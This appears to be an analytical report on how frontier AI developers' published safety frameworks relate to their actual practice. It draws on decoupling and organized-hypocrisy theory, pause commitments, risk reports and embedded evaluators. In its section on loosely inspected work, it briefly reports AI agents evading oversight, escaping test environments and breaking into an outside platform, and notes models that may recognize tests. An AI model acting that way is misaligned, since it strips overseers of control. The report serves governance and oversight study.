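# Decoupling and Organized Hypocrisy in AI Companies' Safety Practice

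## What an AI company's safety structure consists of, and what counts as a gap

In organizational sociology, decoupling is a lasting separation between an organization's formal structure and what its people do. The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in 1977, arguing that organizations adopt many of their rules and offices because outsiders expect them, then keep daily work separate from those rules. The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson later described organized hypocrisy, in which an organization meets conflicting demands through talk, decisions and actions that are inconsistent with one another.

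The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are a newer case for both theories. They have published rules about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Following these rules can be expensive, because a company may have to hold back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) already applies Meyer and Rowan's argument to AI governance, starting from their point that organizations adopt formal structures to stay acceptable under outside pressure.

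### Four terms and a kitchen

An organization's formal structure is the offices, policies, procedures and stated goals it has on paper. In a restaurant kitchen, this includes a temperature log on the refrigerator door, a manager whose duties include checking the log, and a food-safety binder with a rule that cooks must throw out any chicken left unrefrigerated for four hours. Operative practice is what people in the organization do, and what decides the outcome when safety and other aims conflict. In the kitchen, it is what happens to the chicken on a Saturday night when the refrigerator has failed and forty guests have ordered it.

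A hygiene certificate in a restaurant window reassures diners who will never see the kitchen. Their acceptance is an example of legitimacy, the acceptance an organization gets from outsiders and staff because it looks proper and responsible, regardless of its results. An organization's institutional environment is the laws, professional norms and public expectations that define what a proper organization of its kind must have. For a restaurant, these are hygiene regulations, what catering courses teach and the common belief that a decent restaurant has a certificate.

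A gap is a difference between a stated rule and what decides the outcome when following the rule would mean a significant loss. Compliance when little is at stake is weak evidence that there is no gap. A cook who follows a food safety rule on a quiet Tuesday may lose only one tray of food, so an inspector who observes a year of quiet Tuesdays learns almost nothing about what the cook would do on a busy Saturday. For an AI developer, the equivalent of that Saturday might be a finished model failing a safety test in the week a competitor launches.

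### The parts of the structure

The central document is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on catastrophic risk in which a developer sets out what it will test for and what safeguards it will apply. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is now at version 3.4 and which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. Meta has renamed its Frontier AI Framework, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the October 2026 edition as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe risks, including those that have not yet appeared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) divides the contents of frameworks into four parts: identifying risks, analysing them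 against a stated tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

Frameworks mostly work by if-then rules. If a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces many of the threshold definitions in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" threshold, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Developers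 have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

Some developers add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. When METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, all twelve had provisions for updating the policy, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Pause commitments have since become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade nine companies, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

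Developers report on their own models in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a particular model and covers the threats the developer considered, the test results and the safeguards. A risk report is broader, and Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. Each report must assess overall risk and marginal risk (roughly, what Anthropic's models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose) and give the company's reasons for going ahead. It must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument in numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could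 fail, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Williams and Freund welcome these reports but point out that they rely largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

An internal safety advisory body is supposed to examine the evidence on a model and advise the people who decide whether to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also approves the company's threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove that power. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google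 DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Safety teams test models, build safeguards and research methods of control. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has the job of stress-testing models to find the full extent of their abilities, with attention to cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. A company can have a safety framework but hardly any staff to carry it out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

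The board of directors oversees the executives. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its public purpose. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because the marginal risk is low, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Other developers have documented less oversight of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors, and found a role resembling an executive risk officer only at Anthropic.

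Finally, companies make voluntary pledges to governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing among other things to publish a framework, and four more have signed since. In the United States, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can hardly identify gaps between the testing framework and what companies do.

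### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit ended. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR also listed twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (2026), a September study of how developers change their frameworks, also covers twelve, which is the latest figure.

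*Silent Revision* also describes publishing a safety framework as universal among major developers, which is true of the leading American companies but overstated as a general claim. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six companies in late 2025 that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

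Institutional theorists use three processes to explain why organizations in one field come to look alike. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on corporate greenwashing, summarizes them as pressure from powerful parties, imitation under uncertainty, and professional ideas of good practice. Each has some counterpart in AI safety. Governments asked for frameworks at Seoul, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. Many companies modeled their documents on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note. METR and the Frontier Model Forum have written guides to what a framework normally contains. But companies would also copy a safety measure that worked well, so the spread of frameworks does not show why any one company adopted one or whether its staff follow it.

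### Why a gap does not show bad faith

Some gaps are ordinary slippage. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of places where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay looks harmless, but the weak tests are a little more serious, because a model whose ability is underestimated can be wrongly classed as below a threshold. Both items come from the company's own review, which might have left out a less innocent lapse. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months. This closed the gap by loosening the policy, whereas in recoupling an organization closes a gap by bringing its practice up to the policy.

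A company may also find that it made a promise it is unwilling to keep alone. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a pause commitment, with an escape clause that let the company relax it if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment, arguing that if it slowed down by itself, less responsible developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think it better for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow in practice. But they also report that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that some of those people trust its commitments less as a result.

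It is sometimes unclear whether a company had a rule to break. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development. A developer that has committed only to consider a pause can comply without pausing. The researchers also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers caution that written commitments may not reflect actual practice, so a low score is evidence of a thin policy but is little evidence of whether the company follows it.

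Practice can also be stricter than policy. Anthropic's policy lost its pause commitment, but since April 2026 it has included a clarification that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

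In both Meyer and Rowan's theory and Brunsson's, a gap can persist even when an organization's members mean what they say, because it arises from outsiders' demands and the difficulty of meeting them all at once. That makes the theories attractive for AI companies, where the Future of Life Institute judged stated commitments an unreliable guide to actual safety practice but could not determine anyone's motives. It also makes it easy to overestimate how much the theories explain, since competition, inexperience and deliberate deception can produce gaps too. How much of the gap at AI developers do the two theories explain, and when do they predict that it will close?

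## Meyer and Rowan: why formal structure separates from daily work

Before 1977, most organization theorists followed the sociologist Max Weber in explaining formal structure by its usefulness. They held that large organizations need departments, job descriptions and written procedures to coordinate complicated work, and that well-coordinated organizations outcompete the rest. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, objected that this explanation works only if people follow the procedures. Earlier researchers had found that staff often broke rules, left decisions unimplemented and ran inspections too vague to control anything.

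If formal structure often fails to control work, something else must explain why organizations have so much of it. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations adopt many of their structures because society considers those structures proper, and they set out the consequences in six propositions. Their paper is theoretical. They illustrate the propositions with schools, hospitals and businesses, and end with ideas for testing them, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

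### Why organizations adopt structures that may not help

Meyer and Rowan call the rules behind these structures "myths", though a myth in their sense can be true. Under such a rule, people treat a social purpose as a technical problem with a correct procedure, and they accept the rule without checking whether the procedure works. No single organization can easily set the rule aside. For example, psychologists developed a theory of how to select employees, and they certified specialists to apply it. Personnel departments then appeared in all sorts of organizations.

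Proposition 1 is that as such rules arise in a field of work, new organizations form around them and existing ones expand to include them. Proposition 2 is that more modernized societies have more of these rules, covering more areas of life. Together they imply that an organization in a highly modernized society will have a more elaborate structure than one doing equally complex work in a less modernized one. The older theory cannot explain that difference, because it ties structure to the complexity of the work.

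Proposition 3 is that organizations that adopt the accepted structures gain legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the structures improve their work. Following a proper procedure protects managers even when a plan fails, because they can show investors that they decided prudently. An organization without the expected structures looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums and legal liability.

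Meyer and Rowan write that "No Smoking rules and signs, regardless of their enforcement," protect an organization from charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, keep the state from closing its building. They accept that a sign is also an attempt to regulate smoking, but the owner gains the legal protection as soon as the sign is up, even if people keep smoking. Accountants cannot measure what a safety department contributes to output, so they assume that it is necessary and value it using prices from outside the organization. In much the same way, outsiders who judge an AI company by the size of its safety budget use spending in place of a measure of what the safety work contributes.

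### How the structures conflict with the work

The structures an organization is expected to have often clash with efficiency. A bus company has to serve its required routes even when the buses are nearly empty. General rules also fit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum does not suit the students in a class. A capability threshold could fit a model badly for the same reason, because the developer writes it before the model exists.

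The structures can also clash with each other, since they come from different parts of society. Several levels of government and individual teachers may all say that they decide what a school teaches. AI developers face conflicting expectations about openness. Users, investors and policymakers want to verify a company's safeguards, but many of the details are legitimately confidential, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies.

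Meyer and Rowan consider four ways to resolve the conflict between formal structure and daily work, and find each inadequate. An organization could resist the expected structures and rely on its efficiency, but it may be unable to prove that efficiency, and it would lose an important source of support. It could conform rigidly and cut off the outside dealings that make conformity difficult, but its staff and supporters would soon be disillusioned, because they expect the structures to appear to work. It could admit that its structure does not fit its work, but it would lose legitimacy. Or it could promise reform, but it would then be conceding that its present structure is not good enough.

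AI companies have tried at least two of these. Anthropic came close to an open admission when it dropped its pause commitment. Meyer and Rowan would expect such an admission to reduce trust, and Williams and Freund reported a loss of trust. Magic, which develops coding models, has promised reform. In a policy that METR quotes, it commits to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models.

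Meyer and Rowan think the lasting solution is for an organization to decouple its structures from its activities and from each other (Proposition 4). Close control would expose the conflicts and reduce its legitimacy. Decoupling keeps the respectable structure in place while staff adapt to practical demands. As a result, organizations in the same industry tend to look alike on paper but can differ widely in what they do.

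Meyer and Rowan list several signs of decoupling:

- Managers delegate work to professionals and do not oversee it themselves.
- Goals become vague, or name an activity instead of a result. Hospitals treat patients, which is easier to promise than curing them.
- Data on performance disappear. Hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.
- Inspection becomes a ceremony.
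- Staff put a high value on getting along, because they have to settle informally what the rules cannot settle.

Some of the wording in frontier safety frameworks resembles some of these signs. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have accountability provisions, but only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capability during testing. Test results mean little if the testing doesn't do this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all qualify their commitments to outside evaluation with phrases such as "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible".

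These signs are weak evidence on their own. A manager who cannot judge a biological weapons test has good reason to leave it to a specialist, and a company may omit a testing commitment because it is new to the subject.

### Confidence in place of inspection

According to Meyer and Rowan, a decoupled organization keeps functioning through a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs and overlook signs that they are not. They also propose (Proposition 5) that the more an organization's structure comes from myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith to its staff and to outsiders.

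These displays can be honest. Meyer and Rowan write that the resulting confidence "is in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves to a structure also work behind the scenes to keep things running and avoid public embarrassment. An outsider who meets an AI company's safety staff and is impressed by them has learned something about them, but little about whether the company acts on their findings.

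Proposition 6 is that such organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. An inspection implies that people may not be acting competently and in good faith, and it may show that they aren't. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is more stable and certain than relying on inspection. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government usually evaluated social programs it only partly controlled, and not those it fully controlled.

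Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling is good for society. It can protect ineffective work, but they thought it might also serve an organization's larger purposes in the long run by committing people to act in good faith.

### Where an AI developer falls

Organizations decouple to different degrees. Meyer and Rowan place them on a continuum that depends on how outsiders judge them. At one end, organizations whose output buyers can easily evaluate survive by being efficient, so they have to keep structure and work closely aligned. At the other end, organizations whose output is hard to appraise survive by conforming to what people expect of them. For example, customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells and take legal action over a bad one, but it is much harder to challenge the quality of a high school graduate in court.

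In 1977 Meyer and Rowan placed research and development units near schools. An AI developer is largely a research organization, but buyers can test what its research produces. A software firm, for example, can run two models on its own code and compare the results. An AI developer is therefore closer to the carmaker in capability but closer to the school in safety. The restaurant from the previous section has the same split, because diners can taste the food but cannot tell how long the chicken was out of the refrigerator.

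Catastrophic risk is especially hard to judge from results. If a year passes without a catastrophe, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards worked. Even with useless safeguards, there may have been no catastrophe because the model was too weak to do much harm or because nobody tried to misuse it.

Outsiders could learn more by looking inside the company, but they seldom can. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers share private information, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that testing a model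 only through its outputs tends to miss risks, and that there is little consensus on how outside assessors should work or what should happen to their findings.

Charnock and colleagues count only two embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

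### Which parts should be tight and which loose

Meyer and Rowan wrote about whole organizations, but their reasoning also applies to parts of one. Daily work is likely to stay close to the stated rules where an outsider can detect failure or where failure would hurt the company itself. Elsewhere, work can differ more from the rules. The following table applies this reasoning to an AI developer.

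| Part of the work | Who would notice a failure | Expected link between policy and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, speed and reliability of the product | Buyers, within days | Tight |
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | Any user who gets around them | Fairly tight |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The company, if a rival obtains them | Tight against ordinary theft, looser against threats that would mainly harm others |
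| Tests against capability thresholds | Few people, since the company chooses and runs most of the tests | Loose |
| Controls on models in internal use | Almost nobody outside, until an incident | Loose |
| Conditions for pausing | Nobody, until the condition arises | Loosest |

On this reasoning, different parts of a company's safety department fall at different points on the continuum. Users constantly test the safeguards that stop a public chatbot from giving weapons instructions, and they publish their successes in defeating them. The staff who judge whether an unreleased model has crossed a threshold face no such outside testing. A company could therefore do well on the safety work that outsiders see and poorly on the rest, and its record on the visible work would be a poor guide to how it handles what they can't see.

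Recent incidents partly fit this pattern. Charnock and colleagues describe cases in which weak internal monitoring and containment, not yet subject to meaningful independent scrutiny, let AI agents evade oversight, escape test environments and reach outside systems. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during three weeks at Anthropic. But a company that does not know about a flaw is not knowingly ignoring its own policy, and controlling AI agents is a new and difficult technical problem. The incidents are better evidence that uninspected work is often poor than that companies kept up a structure for show. A company may also carry out its policy in full even though the policy does little good, which is means–ends decoupling.

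Later events are harder to reconcile with Proposition 6, which implies that AI developers would try to minimize inspection of their safety work, not invite inspectors in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signaled general support.

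A defender of Meyer and Rowan could answer that inspection can be ceremonial. Whether it is depends on terms that the companies have yet to settle in practice. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of options. At the weak end, the developer chooses when assessments take place and the public learns at most that they happened. At the strong end, evaluators can arrive unannounced, publish detailed reports and take serious concerns to a government body. If Anthropic and OpenAI accept strong terms and keep to them when the findings are embarrassing, Proposition 6 will have failed for two of the leading developers. They would also be moving along the continuum. Meyer and Rowan warned against treating an organization's position on it as permanent, because people can redefine what counts as good output. They describe how American schools went from giving specific training judged by its efficiency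 to offering vaguer services judged by certification. Regular inspection could move AI safety in the opposite direction, away from judgment by certification.

### Did the leading companies write the myths themselves?

In Meyer and Rowan's account, a myth comes from outside the organization. Anthropic's safety policy is hard to describe as giving in to outside expectations, because Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework and then campaigned for others to adopt the idea. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic hoped the policy would be useful to policymakers and other companies. It told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to have such policies. Amodei went further in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, where he hoped governments would take the best elements of each company's policy and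 turn them into testing and auditing regimes.

Meyer and Rowan argued that powerful organizations try to build their own goals and procedures into society's rules, as well as obeying them. Car manufacturers, for example, try to influence public opinion about what makes a good car, the legal standards for a satisfactory one, and how courts decide whether a manufacturer is liable. Rivals then have to compete under rules that suit the established firms. New departments inside companies do something similar when they turn their work into a profession with its own certificates. A rule that one company invents can therefore later bind everyone, including that company.

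That reply explains how a company's own policy can become a myth, but not why the first company adopted the policy, when there was no general expectation to meet. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell help to separate the two cases. The three pressures toward similarity already described (coercion, imitation and professional norms) come from their 1983 article, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, which is quoted in the post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*.

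All three can operate at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells DiMaggio and Powell's example of WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET relied on, so the station was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants, who carry a few standard models from client to client, recommended a more top-down organization. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

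Coercion explains little about Anthropic's adoption of its policy in September 2023, which the company described as unilateral. Imitation and professional norms explain part of the policy's form. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, Anthropic modeled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and credited ARC Evals, now called METR, with originating the broader idea. But Anthropic could borrow the form of a policy without being expected to have one. It may have wanted to solve a problem, to look responsible before anyone asked, or both.

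The reply is stronger for later adopters, most of which published frameworks when all three pressures already existed. Staw and Epstein (2000), summarizing earlier research, report that technical reasons can be important in the early adoption of an innovation but predict adoption less well over time. If this is also true of safety frameworks, companies that adopted them late are more likely to have done so for legitimacy, and their frameworks are more likely to be decoupled from their work. xAI is consistent with this, since it published a framework but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. However, xAI is only one case, and a young company might lack a safety team for other reasons.

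Coercion has since grown stronger. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text METR reproduces, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Illinois' SB 315 requires a yearly third-party audit. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* predicts that such pressure will expand symbolic structures without a matching increase in control, though it is a conceptual paper and offers this as a proposition to test. The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes many organizations formalizing roles, committees and review procedures for responsible AI, and suggests that some of this may already be turning into symbolic compliance. Both state laws address this danger by covering compliance as well as paperwork.

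Under these laws, AI developers also differ from the schools in Meyer and Rowan's account. A school cannot rewrite the state's curriculum, so it has to work around one that does not suit its students. SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework, but the developer sets its own thresholds and can revise them. Companies revise their frameworks often. Meta's had reached version 2.1 by October 2026, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy*. A company that finds a commitment too burdensome can therefore remove it openly instead of quietly ignoring it. The duty to comply may even encourage this, because a regulator can hold a developer to every specific promise it publishes.

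## Brunsson: why organizations talk, decide and act in different directions

Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about the conflict between what outsiders expect an organization to look like and the work it has to do. Brunsson was more interested in outsiders who disagree with one another. A town's voters may want a new school, a new sports hall and lower taxes when the town cannot afford all three. Whatever the town does will disappoint some voters, yet it depends on all of them for support.

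In his article *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), which draws on studies of Swedish local governments, Brunsson argued that an organization facing inconsistent demands can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it decides and a third with what it does. He called this hypocrisy but did not mean it as an accusation. He thought such organizations had good reason to be hypocritical, and that those able to reflect inconsistent demands tended to outlive those that only acted efficiently. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy*, in 1989.

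### Three outputs and 44 investments

An organization can sometimes escape contradictory demands by finding a market in which everyone who matters wants compatible things, or by persuading people that profit is a company's only proper goal. Often neither works, and powerful outsiders still expect companies to make high profits and also to provide many jobs, good working conditions and little pollution.

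Brunsson distinguished three outputs of such an organization. Talk is what it says and writes about itself, including policy statements, annual reports and interviews. Decisions are the choices it announces. Products are what it makes or does, which Brunsson later called action. Making products inconsistent is difficult and expensive, because people can only carry out a complicated project if they work from one plan. Talk and decisions are much easier to vary, as long as nobody has to act on them.

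His best-known example is a Swedish city that had money for only one of the large investments its voters wanted. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 investments, put a new school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they drew up a new list that put the school next to last, just above a project they had formally decided on before the election. A month later they passed a budget that left out both projects but included two from the top of the new list and two from near the bottom. During the following year the city carried out one of those four, a new town hall.

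In less than a year, the city had supported many projects, some only in talk and others in formal decisions, and had built one. Nobody needed to plan this. Brunsson pointed out that an organization can be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent, because different groups produce different outputs. In a budget process, for example, some people argue for spending and others try to limit it, the decision is a compromise between them, and the departments then overspend or underspend.

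The case shows that talk, decisions and action can differ widely, but not that the campaign promise made the school less likely. The city could afford only one of 44 projects, so the school's chances may have been poor from the start. Brunsson's other examples have the same limitation. A liberal government that took office in the late 1970s, after 44 years of socialist rule, carried out Sweden's most extensive nationalization of industry. Brunsson suggested that a party can more easily carry out a policy that contradicts its ideology, but a government of any party might have rescued failing industries.

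### Keeping politics away from action

An organization that only reflected its supporters' disagreements would never get anything done. Brunsson thought that action needs unity, enthusiasm and a readiness to ignore alternatives, while reflecting disagreement needs open conflict, long discussion of problems and careful comparison of options. He argued that unsolvable problems are attractive for reflecting disagreement, because everyone can keep proposing solutions but nobody can demand one. Most organizations have to both act and reflect disagreement, and he found four ways they keep the two apart. He called these methods decoupling too, but this report uses the word in its narrower sense.

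An organization can alternate between debate and action over time. A municipality that Brunsson called Runtown did this in the 1970s. In some periods its politicians debated fiercely and got almost nothing done, at one point deciding both to build a building and not to build it. In others they suppressed their disagreements and carried projects out. Frustration with each kind of period led to the next. An AI developer might similarly encourage debate about risk between launches and discourage it as a launch approaches.

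Organizations can also divide issues into those they fight over and those on which they seek agreement. Swedish councils fought openly over taxes and welfare payments, which a majority vote could settle, but sought agreement on city planning, which needs many people to cooperate. Runtown waited seven years to expand because the majority kept changing its mind about the direction.

Organizations can present themselves differently to different audiences. Local governments negotiated with industrial companies in closed committees, where they hid the usual conflict between parties, then displayed that conflict to voters before elections. An AI developer can do something similar when it writes separate documents for regulators and the public.

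Finally, they can divide the work between subunits. A city council debates in public while a smaller committee gets things done in private. Some Runtown politicians voted for a decision in the closed committee and against it in the open council, because they thought the council was meant to show disagreement. In an AI company, the people who write about risk and the people who ship products usually work in different departments, and both groups may be sincere.

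When an organization's political and administrative units are separate, the outcome depends on which moves first. Brunsson called it implementation when the political unit decides and expects the administration to carry out the decision. He called it legitimation when the administration has already acted, or knows what it wants to do, and persuades the political unit to approve. Implementation leaves plenty of room for debate but often fails because administrators can resist decisions they dislike. There is little room for debate in legitimation, but the people who must do the work already want to do it. Brunsson therefore expected organizations to use legitimation for difficult actions they really wanted, and implementation for actions that were easy, unimportant or unwanted.

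This gives outsiders a reason to check the order of events in a safety review. If a company's safety body sets the conditions for a release before the product team has a finished model, the process is implementation. If the product team brings a finished model and a launch date and asks for approval, it is closer to legitimation. The quality of the review document is less informative, because either process can produce a thorough, well-argued review.

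### How organized hypocrisy differs from decoupling

Both theories describe organizations that do not do what they say, but they differ on how talk affects the chance of action. Suppose that diners complain about the restaurant whose refrigerator failed, and the owner publicly promises to buy a backup. In ordinary implementation, the promise makes the purchase more likely, because staff plan for it and diners expect it. Under decoupling, the promise goes into the food-safety binder, and the purchase depends on cash, as it would have without the promise. Under organized hypocrisy, the promise makes the purchase less likely. It calms the diners, so the owner buys a new oven instead, whereas without the promise the complaints might have continued until the owner gave in.

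T means that a company publicly supports a costly step, and A means that it takes the step. The percentages below are invented. They compare companies under the same outside pressure and assume that 30% of silent companies would take the step.

| Account | Effect of talk on action | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary implementation | P(A given T) > P(A given no T) | 60% against 30% |
| Decoupling | P(A given T) ≈ P(A given no T) | 30% against 30% |
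| Organized hypocrisy | P(A given T) < P(A given no T) | 15% against 30% |

In 1986 Brunsson came close to stating the last of these when he wrote that "a compensating ideology in another direction" makes production easier. He stated it explicitly in a 2003 essay, *Organized Hypocrisy*, where he wrote that talk or decisions in one direction make the corresponding action less likely, and that action in one direction makes the corresponding talk and decisions less likely. A company that is speeding up therefore has more reason to talk about caution, and that talk makes it easier to speed up.

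Decoupling and organized hypocrisy lead to different advice for critics. If a company's safety talk is merely decoupled from its actions, critics lose nothing by accepting it politely while they press for something else, but if it is organized hypocrisy, accepting it removes the pressure that might have led the company to act.

The condition about equal pressure is hard to meet. Public alarm leads companies both to talk and to act, and companies that already plan to act tend to announce it, so a simple comparison of talkative and silent companies would make talk look more effective than it is. A company with a bad record may also talk more because of that record, which would bias the comparison the other way. A single case cannot establish the probabilities, but it can show whether the talk satisfies an audience, whether that audience then relaxes, and whether the company does less as a result.

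### What AI developers' audiences want

AI developers face strong and conflicting demands. Investors want growth. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says the company promoted a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing for the debut. Governments want protection from dangerous models but also want to stay ahead of other countries. Safety advocates want the industry to slow down, and some want it to stop.

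Staff are also an audience for a company's talk about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He offers this as evidence of a "race to the top" in which competition spreads good conduct. Brunsson's theory suggests that a reputation for caution may also attract researchers who might otherwise refuse to build powerful models, and so help the company build them faster. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

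### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published the essay on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the stock market debut. It followed Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which he called on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. The November essay proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI:

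- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models.
- Each company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
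- The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that doesn't preempt (override) stricter state laws in most areas.

All this is talk in Brunsson's sense, but Amodei also announced decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Eadicicco had described a pause in releases, but this passage concerns training. Anthropic also committed to try a 14-day version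 of the waiting period.

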